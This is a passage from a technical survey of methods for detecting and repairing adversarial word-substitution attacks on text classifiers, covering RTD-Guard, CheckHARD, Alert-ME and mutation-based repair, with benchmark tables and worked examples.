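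### RTD-Guard

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ELECTRA, a language model already trained to recognise replaced words. Its training task, replaced token detection, works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. One network hides about 15% of the tokens in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. A second network, the discriminator, then estimates whether each token is original or a replacement. DISP was trained on a similar task using simulated attacks, whereas ELECTRA was trained on ordinary text.

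RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training, in four steps:

1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It sends the original input and the masked version to the target model, and calculates S_x = (f(x)_c − f(x^m)_c)², where x is the input, x^m is the masked version and c is the label for x.
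4. It flags the text if S_x is greater than a threshold, normally 0.09.

Since 0.09 is 0.3 squared, the text is flagged when the confidence in its label moves by more than 0.3 in either direction.

BERT labelled one test text, a news item about an email scam, as science and technology. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT then labelled the item as world news with a confidence of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion", part of "leiter" and an unaltered "chief" earlier in the text. With these words masked, BERT labelled the item as science and technology with a confidence of 0.96, which leaves at most 0.04 for world news. S_x is therefore at least (0.54 − 0.04)², or 0.25, well above the threshold.

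RTD-Guard does not have to find every perturbed word. In a report on Olympic cycling, an attack had changed 11 words, and RTD-Guard masked only five of them. Masking these five changed BERT's label from science and technology, with a confidence of 0.63, back to sports, with a confidence of 0.98. The attacked report contained phrases such as "the gold decorating", which a reader would also find suspicious.

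Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on AG News, IMDB and Yelp, with a fine-tuned BERT as the target model. They took the adversarial texts from Yoo and colleagues' published collection, which covers TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted. The table gives some of the true positive rates at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Detector | AG News, PWWS | AG News, BAE | IMDB, BAE | IMDB, TFAdjusted | Yelp, PWWS |
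|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 66.2% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 37.6% |
| FGWS | 91.0% | 65.0% | 62.1% | 72.6% | 88.9% |
| RDE | 89.7% | 89.6% | 93.1% | 98.7% | 83.8% |
| WDR | 94.2% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 98.2% | 94.5% |
| GradMask | 90.9% | 90.6% | 92.3% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| RTD-Guard | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 97.6% |

RTD-Guard had the best or joint best results in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was TFAdjusted on IMDB, where RDE and WDR did better. RTD-Guard did well against BAE even though BAE's substitutes fit their context. ELECTRA's discriminator was trained on similar substitutes, which also came from a masked language model.

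Which words were masked mattered more than how they were removed. Against PWWS on AG News, the true positive rate was 98.1% when Zhu and colleagues used masks, 96.8% when they used unknown-word markers, 96.2% when they deleted the words, and 97.4% when a language model filled the gaps. The discriminator's size made more difference against some attacks. Against BAE on the same dataset, the smallest ELECTRA model (14 million parameters) caught 90.9%, while the largest (335 million) caught 98.1%.

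Several features of the test favoured RTD-Guard or left its limits unexplored:

- It included no short sentences like those in SST-2, where RDE and WDR's results were weakest on similar material. Five masked words would be about a quarter of a 19-word sentence.
- BERT was the only target model, although GradMask's results show how much a detector can depend on the classifier.
- Zhu and colleagues list BERT's accuracy on the IMDB texts as 99.0%, compared with 90.9% in the TextFooler experiments. If few of the originals were misclassified, the test contained few of the texts that tend to cause false alarms.
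- They left VoteTRANS out of the accuracy comparison because of the number of queries it needs, so the results do not show whether RTD-Guard is more accurate than a label-change detector.

RTD-Guard also needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text, and Zhu and colleagues do not expect it to work reliably across languages.

### Influential words and suspicious words

GradMask and RTD-Guard both mask a few words and measure the change in confidence. When more words were masked, GradMask's F1 fell, mainly because it flagged more original texts, while RTD-Guard's stayed about the same or improved. Zhu and colleagues therefore limited GradMask to masking one word in the comparison above, or two against TFAdjusted.

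They attribute the difference to what gradients measure, which is each word's influence on the current prediction. In an adversarial text, the perturbed words have a strong influence, but in an original text, the most influential words are the ones that carry its meaning. In a hypothetical review, "A wonderful first film from Kowalczyk", gradient ranking would probably put "wonderful" first. Masking that word would remove the only clear reason to call the review positive, so the classifier's confidence would fall and GradMask would raise a false alarm.

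ELECTRA ranks words by how badly they fit their context. According to Zhu and colleagues, the highest-ranked words in original texts are usually names, rare terms and connecting words. In the same review, ELECTRA might choose "Kowalczyk", and the predicted label would stay the same without it.

This account explains why masking many influential words at once is risky, but a detector can still use gradients. GradMLMD also ranks words by gradient and tests 30% of them, with little loss of accuracy. It replaces only one word at a time, so the rest of an original text can still support the correct label.

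### What each detector needs

The detectors differ as much in the access they require as in their accuracy. The query counts in the table are for a text of n words and include the first query, which obtains the label.

| Detector | Needs adversarial texts | Needs from the target model | Queries to the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | For training | Nothing | None |
| Perplexity | No | Nothing | None |
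| FGWS | To set the frequency threshold | Confidence scores, word counts from the training data | 2 |
| SEPP | For training | Confidence scores | 1, plus 1 to each other classifier |
| WDR | For training | Raw or confidence scores | n + 1 |
| RDE | No | Internal features, training texts | 1 |
| GradMask | No | Confidence scores, gradients | 2 |
| MLMD | To set the threshold | Hard labels | 3n + 1 |
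| GradMLMD | To set the threshold | Hard labels, gradients | About 0.9n + 1 |
| RTD-Guard | No | Confidence scores | 2 |

The entry for FGWS is open to dispute. Zhu and colleagues classify it as needing no adversarial training data, but Mozes and colleagues used texts from a simple attack to choose δ, and Yoo and colleagues list this as a requirement.

Detectors that use confidence scores don't work as designed when the target model returns only a hard label. WDR would keep only the sign of each reaction, not its size. FGWS and RTD-Guard could check whether their replacements change the label, but they would miss a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.60. DISP and perplexity would still work because they don't use the target model, but both missed many substitutions in the tests above. Of the methods in the table, only MLMD achieves high accuracy using hard labels alone, and it needs three queries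 for every word.

How much this restriction matters depends on who runs the detector. The operator of a classifier can normally read its scores and internal values, and so can use any of these methods. A business that sends its texts to another company's classifier may receive only the label.

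## Detecting an attack by label changes, word by word

CheckHARD, which Nguyen-Son and colleagues published in December 2022, detects attacks by using how easily a fooled model's prediction changes. It flags a text as adversarial if replacing any one of its words changes the target model's hard label often enough.

### The procedure

CheckHARD needs an auxiliary attack, such as PWWS, to supply substitutes for each word and constraints on their use. It doesn't use the attack's search or its confidence scores. It can also use support models, which are other classifiers trained for the same task. Detection has seven steps:

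1. The target model F gives the incoming text X a hard label, F(X).
2. CheckHARD selects the words to test. By default it tests all of them, but a user can limit it to a random share, τ (tau).
3. For one selected word, the auxiliary attack supplies substitutes. Putting each of them in the word's place gives the transformation set.
4. CheckHARD drops the versions that break the auxiliary attack's constraints. With PWWS, this rules out any change to a stop word.
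5. The target model and any support models label the remaining versions.
6. CheckHARD calculates the difference rate, R, which is the share of these labels that differ from F(X).
7. If R is greater than a threshold, λ_adv, CheckHARD flags the text and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next word. If no word exceeds the threshold, the text passes as original.

For word i, the difference rate is

R_i = D_i / (n_i × m)

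Here n_i is the number of versions left after step 4, m is the number of classifiers that label them, and D_i is the number of labels that differ from F(X).

Each version differs from the incoming text by one word, so if an attack changed three words, CheckHARD never restores all three at once. It relies on one replacement being enough to change the label. The constraints in step 4 compare each version with the incoming text because the detector has no access to the original.

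Because R is a share, a word with 20 substitutes is no more likely to look suspicious than a word with five. But R is a coarse measure when a word has few substitutes. With only one allowed substitute and no support model, R is either 0 or 1, so a single changed label is enough to flag the text. Most words have more than one substitute, and in their later work on VoteTRANS, Nguyen-Son and colleagues report that PWWS has an average of 10.7 per word on AG News.

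The word with the highest R determines the result, so the order of testing affects only how soon CheckHARD stops. The threshold comes from validation data (872 sentences for SST-2 and 1,000 reviews for IMDB). CheckHARD does not train a detector, but choosing a good threshold presumably still requires some adversarial texts. The difference rates also help CheckHARD correct wrong labels and suggest which words an attacker changed.

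### A worked example

The CNN wrongly labels "A warm, laughable, charter film" negative. Nguyen-Son and colleagues found that replacing "charter" often corrects the label, while replacing "film" does not. The counts in the following table and the threshold of 0.6 for the CNN alone are invented. The last two columns assume that RoBERTa, the support model, labels every version positive.

| Word | Versions | CNN labels that differ | R, CNN alone | RoBERTa labels that differ | R with RoBERTa |
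|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| laughable | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.70 |
| charter | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 | 0.92 |
| film | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |

The article "A" is a stop word, so it has no versions. When CheckHARD uses only the CNN and tests the words in reading order, it does not flag the text at "warm" or "laughable", but flags it at "charter", where R is 5/6, or 0.83. It does not need to test "film", where R would be 0.

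The unaltered review, "A warm, funny, engaging film", can also have a fragile word. Suppose three of five substitutes for "engaging" make the CNN's label negative. R is then 0.60, just low enough to pass. If RoBERTa labels all five versions positive, only three of the ten labels differ and R falls to 0.30. In this invented case, adding the support model widens the gap in R between the two reviews from 0.23 (0.83 − 0.60) to 0.62 (0.92 − 0.30).

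### What a support model adds to the difference rate

With one support model, R is the average of two rates, because both classifiers label the same versions:

R = (r_target + r_support) / 2

If the support model disagrees with the target model's label on every version, r_support is 1 and R is at least 0.5, even for an unaltered word such as "film". If it always agrees, r_support is 0 and R is at most 0.5. At a threshold near 0.5, CheckHARD with one stable support model therefore mostly checks whether the two classifiers disagree.

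That check would need only one query to each classifier. Nguyen-Son and colleagues did not test it, but we can roughly estimate its false positive rate from the classifiers' accuracy. The CNN misclassified 18.1% of the unaltered SST-2 sentences and RoBERTa 4.7%. With two classes, the classifiers disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so they must have disagreed on at least 13.4% of the sentences. CheckHARD with RoBERTa wrongly flagged 12.5% of the originals in the PWWS test. Its replacements may therefore have prevented some false alarms, but the two figures are close.

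### Results against ten attacks

The main experiment used SST-2, with the CNN as the target model and RoBERTa as the support model. At the time, TextAttack contained 16 attacks on text classifiers, and Nguyen-Son and colleagues chose ten to represent them. They left out several attacks closely related to the chosen ones and two with narrow uses, including one that succeeded on only 2.3% of short texts. Two of the ten, DeepWordBug and Pruthi, alter characters within words, and TextBugger alters both characters and words. The others alter only whole words.

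In each test, the auxiliary attack was the same one that had produced the adversarial texts. The results therefore apply to a defender who already knows which attack to expect.

Nguyen-Son and colleagues compared CheckHARD only with FGWS, a detector that replaces rare words with common ones. They objected that the published tests of WDR had ignored original texts that the target model misclassified, and that several other recent detectors worked only with transformers, such as BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives each detector's true positive rate and, in brackets, its false positive rate. The last column recalculates CheckHARD's F1 from these rates for equal numbers of adversarial and original texts.

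| Attack | FGWS, TPR (FPR) | CheckHARD, TPR (FPR) | FGWS, F1 | CheckHARD, published F1 | CheckHARD, F1 with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 17.5% (10.2%) | 75.3% (14.9%) | 27.4% | 77.2% | 79.2% |
| Pruthi | 22.6% (11.3%) | 68.4% (12.9%) | 33.8% | 66.1% | 75.5% |
| TextBugger | 37.6% (11.0%) | 85.4% (12.5%) | 50.6% | 83.7% | 86.3% |
| TextFooler | 43.2% (11.0%) | 88.3% (11.9%) | 56.1% | 87.0% | 88.2% |
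| IGA | 48.5% (11.0%) | 91.5% (11.3%) | 60.8% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Faster Alzantot | 53.2% (11.0%) | 87.4% (9.3%) | 64.8% | 86.0% | 88.9% |
| Kuleshov | 49.5% (11.0%) | 84.9% (9.4%) | 61.7% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| BAE | 22.0% (11.1%) | 80.2% (12.1%) | 33.1% | 79.1% | 83.4% |
| PSO | 40.3% (11.1%) | 78.6% (15.7%) | 53.3% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| PWWS | 68.5% (11.1%) | 89.2% (12.5%) | 76.3% | 86.9% | 88.4% |

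CheckHARD had a higher F1 than FGWS against every attack. Against Faster Alzantot and Kuleshov, it caught far more adversarial texts and raised fewer false alarms, so a looser threshold cannot explain the whole difference. Its advantage was smallest against PWWS, which uses the kind of rare substitutes that FGWS is best suited to detect. Its large advantages against DeepWordBug and Pruthi mean less, because those attacks misspell words. FGWS was designed for whole-word substitutions, and a misspelt word usually has no entry in a list of synonyms.

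The two published F1 columns are not strictly comparable. Mozes and colleagues designed the FGWS evaluation to average results over 10,000 random sets of originals, each as large as the set of adversarial texts. The published FGWS scores match this method. CheckHARD's scores match a test with all 1,821 originals and only the successful attacks. For PWWS, that means about 1,409 adversarial texts. CheckHARD caught about 1,257 of them, missed 152, and raised 228 false alarms. F1 is then 2 × 1,257 / (2 × 1,257 + 152 + 228), or 86.9%, which matches the published figure.

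The extra originals lower CheckHARD's precision, so the published comparison understates its advantage. The effect is largest for the Pruthi attack, which fooled the CNN on only about 610 sentences. CheckHARD's F1 on that attack is 66.1%, its lowest, but would be 75.5% with equal numbers of original and attacked sentences.

Among the attacks that substitute whole words, CheckHARD caught the smallest shares of texts from PSO and BAE, and the largest share from IGA. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers were much less likely to give the right label to texts from PSO and BAE than to texts from IGA. Some of the texts that CheckHARD missed may therefore have been reviews whose opinion the attack had changed, so a good support model would agree with the new label.

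### Results for four target models

A second experiment used PWWS as both the attack and the auxiliary attack, against four target models on SST-2 and IMDB. When RoBERTa was the target model, the support model was XLNet, another pretrained language model, because RoBERTa could not be its own support model.

| Test set | Target model | Support model | FGWS, F1 | CheckHARD, F1 | Difference in points |
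|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | CNN | RoBERTa | 76.3% | 86.9% | 10.6 |
| SST-2 | LSTM | RoBERTa | 75.7% | 85.3% | 9.6 |
| SST-2 | BERT | RoBERTa | 84.6% | 86.1% | 1.5 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | XLNet | 84.4% | 87.3% | 2.9 |
| IMDB | CNN | RoBERTa | 84.4% | 91.6% | 7.2 |
| IMDB | LSTM | RoBERTa | 80.9% | 92.4% | 11.5 |
| IMDB | BERT | RoBERTa | 89.3% | 94.9% | 5.6 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | XLNet | 91.8% | 95.9% | 4.1 |

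CheckHARD's advantage over FGWS was smaller when the target model was BERT or RoBERTa, especially on SST-2. On that dataset, FGWS scored more than eight points higher with BERT than with the CNN, while CheckHARD's score stayed about the same. If CheckHARD's F1 again includes all the originals, using equal numbers of original and attacked texts would raise its SST-2 scores by roughly a point, but its advantage with BERT and RoBERTa would still be modest.

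Both detectors did better on IMDB, even though an average IMDB review contains 236 words and one fragile word is enough for CheckHARD to raise a false alarm. A long review usually expresses the same opinion many times, so replacing one word of an unaltered review rarely changes the label.

A poor setup does not appear to have lowered the FGWS scores. Mozes and colleagues had themselves reported an F1 of 83.9% for FGWS against PWWS with a CNN on IMDB, almost the same as the 84.4% in the CheckHARD experiments. With a CNN on SST-2, they reported only 63.9%, compared with 76.3% in the CheckHARD experiments, although the two groups used different CNNs and different implementations of PWWS.

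CheckHARD can also be roughly compared with recent detectors, because FGWS was tested alongside both. Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured an F1 of 89.1% for FGWS against PWWS, with BERT on IMDB, close to the 89.3% in the table. In the same test, RTD-Guard scored 93.0%, GradMask 91.7% and WDR 91.4%. CheckHARD's 94.9% would put it slightly ahead of all three, and it uses neither confidence scores nor gradients. But the two sets of experiments used different texts and copies of BERT, so a gap of two or three points does not establish a ranking.

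### How much of the gain comes from the support model

Nguyen-Son and colleagues repeated the PWWS test on SST-2 with different support models and with none to measure the effect of support. The target model was the CNN, and PWWS was again the auxiliary attack. ALBERT, which appears in the table, is a compact variant of BERT.

| Detector | Support | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FGWS | – | 76.3% |
| CheckHARD | None | 77.2% |
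| CheckHARD | LSTM | 78.3% |
| CheckHARD | ALBERT | 84.6% |
| CheckHARD | DistilBERT | 85.3% |
| CheckHARD | BERT | 86.3% |
| CheckHARD | RoBERTa | 86.9% |
| CheckHARD | LSTM and RoBERTa | 84.3% |
| CheckHARD | ALBERT, DistilBERT and BERT | 85.1% |

Without support, CheckHARD's F1 was only 0.9 points higher than that of FGWS. Adding RoBERTa raised it by another 9.7 points, so more than 90% of the published gain over FGWS came from a stronger second classifier. Correcting for the different ways of counting originals reduces this share a little. With equal numbers, CheckHARD would score about 79% alone, assuming it flagged 10% to 20% of the originals, and 88.4% with RoBERTa. Support would still account for 9 or 10 points of the 12-point gain over FGWS.

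The LSTM added only 1.1 points. It was barely more accurate than the CNN on unaltered sentences, whereas RoBERTa was 13.4 points more accurate. Using several support models was no better than using the best one alone. Each additional model reduces the weight of the target model's own label changes in R, but chance could explain some of the small differences between the larger support models.

A defender who has RoBERTa could use it to replace the CNN, which would improve accuracy at once, although attackers could then target RoBERTa instead. Using a second model for support is easier to justify when the operator cannot replace the target model, or when the two models are similarly accurate but make different mistakes. The tests on BERT and RoBERTa are closer to the second case, and in those tests CheckHARD's advantage on SST-2 was only 1.5 to 2.9 points.

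### Detection from a few random words

Tests with a smaller τ provide further evidence that much of CheckHARD's detection performance comes from the support model. On IMDB, with the CNN as the target model and RoBERTa as the support model, CheckHARD's F1 was 91.6% when it tested every word and still 85.7% when it tested a random 3% of them.

Three per cent of an average IMDB review is about seven words, which would seldom include a perturbed word. In a separate test on PWWS texts that had fooled the same CNN, Nguyen-Son and colleagues picked five words at random from each review, and these included a perturbed word in 8.2% of the reviews. For seven words, the share would be about 11%. Yet a detector with an F1 of 85.7% must flag at least 75% of the adversarial texts, even if it raises no false alarms. Most of the detections must therefore have come from replacing words that the attack had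 not changed.

The support model is the most likely explanation. If RoBERTa was not fooled, it would disagree with the CNN whichever word CheckHARD replaced. General instability in the adversarial texts may also have contributed, as in the work of Tuck and Verma. Running the same test without the support model could distinguish between the two, but the published results for small values of τ all use RoBERTa.

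On SST-2, testing 30% of the words gave an F1 of 80.0%, compared with 86.9% when testing all of them. Both reduced versions still scored higher than FGWS, which had 76.3% on SST-2 and 84.4% on IMDB.

### When the auxiliary attack is the wrong one

A defender may not know which attack to expect. To test this case, Nguyen-Son and colleagues kept PWWS as the actual attack on the CNN, again on SST-2, and used each of the other nine attacks as the auxiliary attack.

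| Auxiliary attack | Type of change | F1 without support | F1 with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS (same as the actual attack) | WordNet synonyms | 77.2% | 86.9% |
| Pruthi | Characters | 73.1% | 79.8% |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | 73.1% | 82.0% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 72.5% | 80.1% |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 68.9% | 80.7% |
| TextFooler | Embedding neighbours | 68.6% | 83.6% |
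| Kuleshov | Embedding neighbours | 68.6% | 83.6% |
| IGA | Embedding neighbours | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| PSO | HowNet | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Faster Alzantot | Embedding neighbours | 66.7% | 80.5% |

Without support, every mismatched version scored lower than FGWS, with an F1 between 66.7% and 73.1%. These scores are poor, because a detector that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 61% on a test with 1,821 originals and 1,409 adversarial texts.

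The drop probably occurs because PWWS can often reverse its own substitutions, since WordNet's synonyms are mutual. But a different source of substitutes may not include the original word.

It is less clear why Pruthi and TextBugger, which can alter characters, did better as auxiliary attacks than all four that use embedding neighbours. Misspelling a perturbed word may turn it into an unknown word and remove its influence on the CNN, much as WDR does when it hides words. But DeepWordBug also misspells words, and its F1 was about the same as TextFooler's.

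Adding RoBERTa as support raised the F1 for the nine mismatched attacks by 6.7 to 15.0 points, to between 79.8% and 83.6%. The choice of auxiliary attack also mattered less with RoBERTa, as would be expected if many detections come from disagreement between the classifiers. Knowing the attack still helped, since the matched version with RoBERTa scored 3.3 points higher than the best mismatched one.

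Nguyen-Son and colleagues themselves describe CheckHARD without a support model as unstable when the auxiliary attack differs from the actual one. They recommend adding a support model, which is a second classifier with the same classes, although this increases the running time. Such a classifier may not exist for an operator's own categories, and the choice can be limited even for public test sets. In their VoteTRANS experiments on Yelp, they used ALBERT because TextAttack had no RoBERTa classifier for that collection.

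### Longer changes and other tasks

CheckHARD can use auxiliary attacks that change characters or words, but Nguyen-Son and colleagues leave attacks on phrases and whole sentences as an open problem. If an attacker rewrites "I would not watch it again" as "once was enough for me", no single-word replacement restores the original phrase. A strong support model might still predict a different label from the target model for such a text, but the experiments include no such attacks.

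The method also depends on a fixed set of classes, so that two labels are either the same or different. In translation, replacing a word should normally change the output, so a change is not a sign of an attack. To use CheckHARD for translation or question answering, researchers would need to measure how much an output has changed and distinguish expected changes from suspicious ones.

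## Correcting the label and finding the changed words

*Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons not to simply reject a text that a detector has flagged. False alarms would block ordinary users, a platform such as Wikipedia can hardly refuse every suspicious edit, and an attacker could disrupt a service by flooding it with texts that it has to reject. The alternative is to work out the correct label. CheckHARD does this with the difference rate, R, which it also uses to detect attacks and to suggest which words an attacker changed.

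### Correction by reversing the label

To correct labels, CheckHARD compares each word's R with a second threshold, λ_mis, set separately on validation data. If any word's R exceeds λ_mis, CheckHARD treats the input's label as wrong, stops checking words, and takes a vote among the labels collected so far that differ from that label. If no word's R exceeds λ_mis, it keeps the label.

The threshold applies to any misclassified text, whether or not an attacker caused the mistake, because Nguyen-Son and colleagues found that the two kinds behave alike.

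In the invented counts for "A warm, laughable, charter film", two replacements for "laughable" and five for "charter" changed the CNN's label from negative to positive. If CheckHARD stops at "charter", there are seven votes, all for "positive". With two classes, any label other than "negative" must be "positive", so correcting the label means reversing it.

The CheckHARD experiments did not test the vote because both of their datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, have only two classes. The vote would matter for AG News, which has four topics. If a text labelled "business" received six votes for science and technology and three for world news, CheckHARD would choose science and technology, which could also be wrong.

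### Accuracy on attacked and original texts

The table shows the accuracy of four target models before and after correction. PWWS was the attack, and CheckHARD used RoBERTa as the support model, or XLNet when RoBERTa was the target.

| Test set | Target model | Attacked, no correction | Attacked, FGWS | Attacked, CheckHARD | Original, no correction | Original, FGWS | Original, CheckHARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
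| SST-2 | CNN | 4.5% | 65.5% | 95.6% | 81.9% | 76.3% | 88.3% |
| SST-2 | LSTM | 4.7% | 69.0% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 76.2% | 88.1% |
| SST-2 | BERT | 13.6% | 75.5% | 90.5% | 93.3% | 91.3% | 89.2% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 15.0% | 76.7% | 89.1% | 95.3% | 92.0% | 89.0% |
| IMDB | CNN | 0.0% | 71.6% | 97.6% | 86.1% | 85.4% | 90.3% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 0.0% | 75.1% | 97.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.6% | 77.5% | 96.4% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
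| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.5% | 86.8% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

A corrector's results on attacked texts look better than they are, and they mean little without its results on the original texts. The CNN was right on only 4.5% of the attacked SST-2 sentences, so a rule that reversed every label would be right on 95.5% of them, almost the same as CheckHARD. The same rule would reduce accuracy on the original sentences from 81.9% to 18.1%.

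Attacks that often fail are a harder test because the corrector must also leave many correct labels unchanged. After the Pruthi attack, the CNN was still right on 48.4% of the sentences. CheckHARD raised this to 78.6%, while reversing every label would have given 51.6%. After BAE, CheckHARD raised accuracy from 25.3% to 85.4%, compared with 74.7% for reversing every label. It also had a higher corrected accuracy than FGWS for all ten attacks.

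On original SST-2 sentences, correction helped the CNN and the LSTM but harmed BERT and RoBERTa, probably because of the quality of the support model. RoBERTa is far more accurate than the CNN, so when the two disagree, the CNN is usually wrong. BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate, so when they disagree, it is much harder to tell which one is wrong.

CheckHARD can lower overall accuracy if attacks are rare. With BERT on SST-2, it lowers accuracy by 4.1 points on original sentences and raises it by 76.9 points on attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 5% of incoming texts are attacked. For RoBERTa, the threshold is about 8%. IMDB shows no such trade-off, since accuracy on original reviews rose slightly for all four models.

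In all these figures, a label counts as correct if it matches the label of the text before the attack. If an attack has changed the opinion in a review, restoring the old label still counts as a success, even though that label no longer describes the text.

### The support model on its own

Without a support model, CheckHARD raised the CNN's accuracy on the attacked SST-2 sentences from 4.5% to 82.4%. This accuracy was 16.9 points higher than with FGWS, although the same version's detection F1 was only 0.9 points higher. Nguyen-Son and colleagues do not report how this version affected original sentences, so part of the gain could have come from reversing labels too readily. With auxiliary attacks other than PWWS, the corrected accuracy without support was between 67.4% and 77.6%.

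Adding an LSTM as support raised the figure from 82.4% to 87.3%, and adding RoBERTa raised it to 95.6%. As with detection, it would be simpler to use RoBERTa's label instead of the CNN's. On original texts, RoBERTa alone is more accurate than even the corrected CNN, by 7.0 points on SST-2 and 4.8 on IMDB.

The published experiments do not test RoBERTa alone on sentences altered to fool the CNN, so they do not show how it compares with CheckHARD on attacked texts. On an equal mixture of original and attacked SST-2 sentences, RoBERTa would match CheckHARD if it labelled 88.6% of the attacked ones correctly.

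Results from other classifiers are mixed. The reviews that Maheshwary and colleagues altered to fool BERT seldom fooled a CNN, but Dong and colleagues found much more transfer between two weaker models. Of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences that TextBugger altered to fool a CNN, 54.6% also fooled an LSTM, and on IMDB the share was 31.3%. RoBERTa is much stronger than an LSTM and would probably be fooled by fewer of them, but only a direct test could confirm this.

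### Suggesting the changed words

CheckHARD calculates R for every word and suggests the k words with the highest values as the perturbed ones. By default, k is 1, because about half of the adversarial SST-2 texts have only one changed word. The table shows how often the suggestions included a perturbed word when PWWS attacked the CNN. FGWS suggests the rarest words.

| Words suggested | SST-2, random | SST-2, FGWS | SST-2, CheckHARD | IMDB, random | IMDB, FGWS | IMDB, CheckHARD |
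|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | 69.2% | 77.3% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 83.3% | 95.8% | 5.0% | 15.7% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 86.0% | 98.8% | 8.2% | 31.8% | 98.3% |

CheckHARD's advantage is small on short sentences and very large on long reviews. A review of more than 200 words usually contains some rare words of its own, such as actors' names, and these probably push PWWS's substitutes down the FGWS list. R measures a word's effect on the label, so a rare name without one gets a low rank.

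This measure is lenient, however, because a result counts as a hit if any of the k suggestions is a changed word, even if the other suggestions are wrong or the list misses other changed words. If an attack changed one word and CheckHARD suggests five, at least four of the suggestions are wrong even when the result is a hit.

The paper's description and its pseudo-code also differ on whether support models are used in this task. The paper describes them as unnecessary because the attack fools only the target model, but the pseudo-code adds their labels whenever k is greater than zero, which is when suggestions are requested. The difference may matter little in practice, because a support model that gives every version the same label adds the same amount to R for every word and so doesn't change the order.

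*Alert-ME* (Sabir, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter test, in which a classifier had to mark each word as changed or unchanged. The classifier used six kinds of evidence, including a word's influence on the prediction, its rarity, and whether removing it changes the label. With BERT on SST-2, it missed 33.3% of the changed words and wrongly marked 20.5% of the unchanged ones. On IMDB, it missed 37.3% and wrongly marked 26.4%, or about 40 unchanged words in a review of 161 words, the median length in the test. It still had a higher balanced accuracy than rankings by rarity or influence alone. Finding every changed word therefore seems much harder than finding one.

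### Replacing suspicious words

CheckHARD outputs a new label but leaves the text unchanged. Other methods repair the text and then run the target model on it again. DISP replaces the words it has marked with near neighbours that fit the context, while FGWS reuses the version with common words that it made for detection. Both depend on choosing the right words, and neither tests a replacement on the target model before choosing it.

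Alert-ME adds this check. For each suspect word, it collects up to ten candidates from each of three sources: WordNet, an embedding space and BERT's masked language model. It scores each candidate by adding four quantities:

- the fall in the target model's confidence in its current label
- the similarity between the text before and after the replacement
- the similarity between the two words
- the candidate's frequency in the training data

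Alert-ME keeps the best candidate if it lowers the model's confidence or changes the label. The repair is complete when the label has changed and Alert-ME's detector no longer flags the text. If the candidates run out first, Alert-ME sends a human analyst an alert with a log of the suspect words and the attempted repair.

Sabir and colleagues tested this on BERT and RoBERTa with seven attacks. The repair gave the right label to a median of 96.7% of the texts flagged by the detector on Yelp and 96.2% on IMDB, but only 80.5% on AG News. They attribute the lower figure to AG News having more classes. CheckHARD might lose accuracy for the same reason, since correcting a news topic label means choosing among three others.

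The method did worst on false alarms, where it kept the true label in only 69.2% of cases. Its stopping rule probably contributes, because when the detector flags an original text that already has the right label, the search succeeds only if it finds a version with a wrong label.

Overall accuracy was 84% without alerts and 89% with them, but the higher figure counts a wrong label as a success if it comes with an alert. The extra five percentage points are mistakes that an analyst would be alerted to and might correct. The calculation does not penalize alerts about correctly labelled texts, so it does not show how much unnecessary work the alerts would create.

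### Repair by repeated mutation

Dong and colleagues use the attackers' own techniques to produce many variants of a suspicious text, and let two classifiers vote on the label. The first step is to decide whether the text needs repair. It does if the two classifiers give it different labels, or if their probabilities differ too much according to the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

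Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the two models give to class i. For example, an attack turned a favourable film review into "a delightful childish trifle that can bring laughter and a smile". A CNN and an LSTM both labelled it negative, with probabilities of 0.966 and 0.681. Comparing the labels alone would have missed the attack, but D was 0.26, above the threshold of 0.11.

The method then creates variants in one of three ways. It can replace up to four random words with near neighbours, replace the words that contribute most to D, or translate the text into another language and back. It discards any variant that its own detector flags. For each candidate label, it then calculates

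ratio = (p₁/p₀)^z × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(k−z)

where k is the number of variants left and z is the number with that label. In the main experiments, p₀ was 0.96 and p₁ was 0.64. Each vote for a label therefore multiplies its ratio by two thirds, and each vote against multiplies it by nine. The method accepts a label when the ratio falls to one ninth, and rejects it when the ratio reaches nine. Six unanimous votes are enough, but a single vote against raises the number needed in favour to 11.

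With much stricter settings, the search can take far longer. In one case, an attack changed the business headline "US city moves to stop Monkey Parking" to "States city turns to stop Monkey Parking", which the classifier labelled science and technology. The method accepted "business" on its 627th attempt.

The table gives the average share of texts repaired for a CNN and an LSTM on three collections. The SEAs attack itself works by translating a text into another language and back.

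| How the variants were made | SEAs | TextBugger, synonyms only | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 41.2% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| Words that contribute most to D | 48.5% | 63.8% | 50.9% |
| Translation and back | 74.6% | 84.3% | 72.7% |

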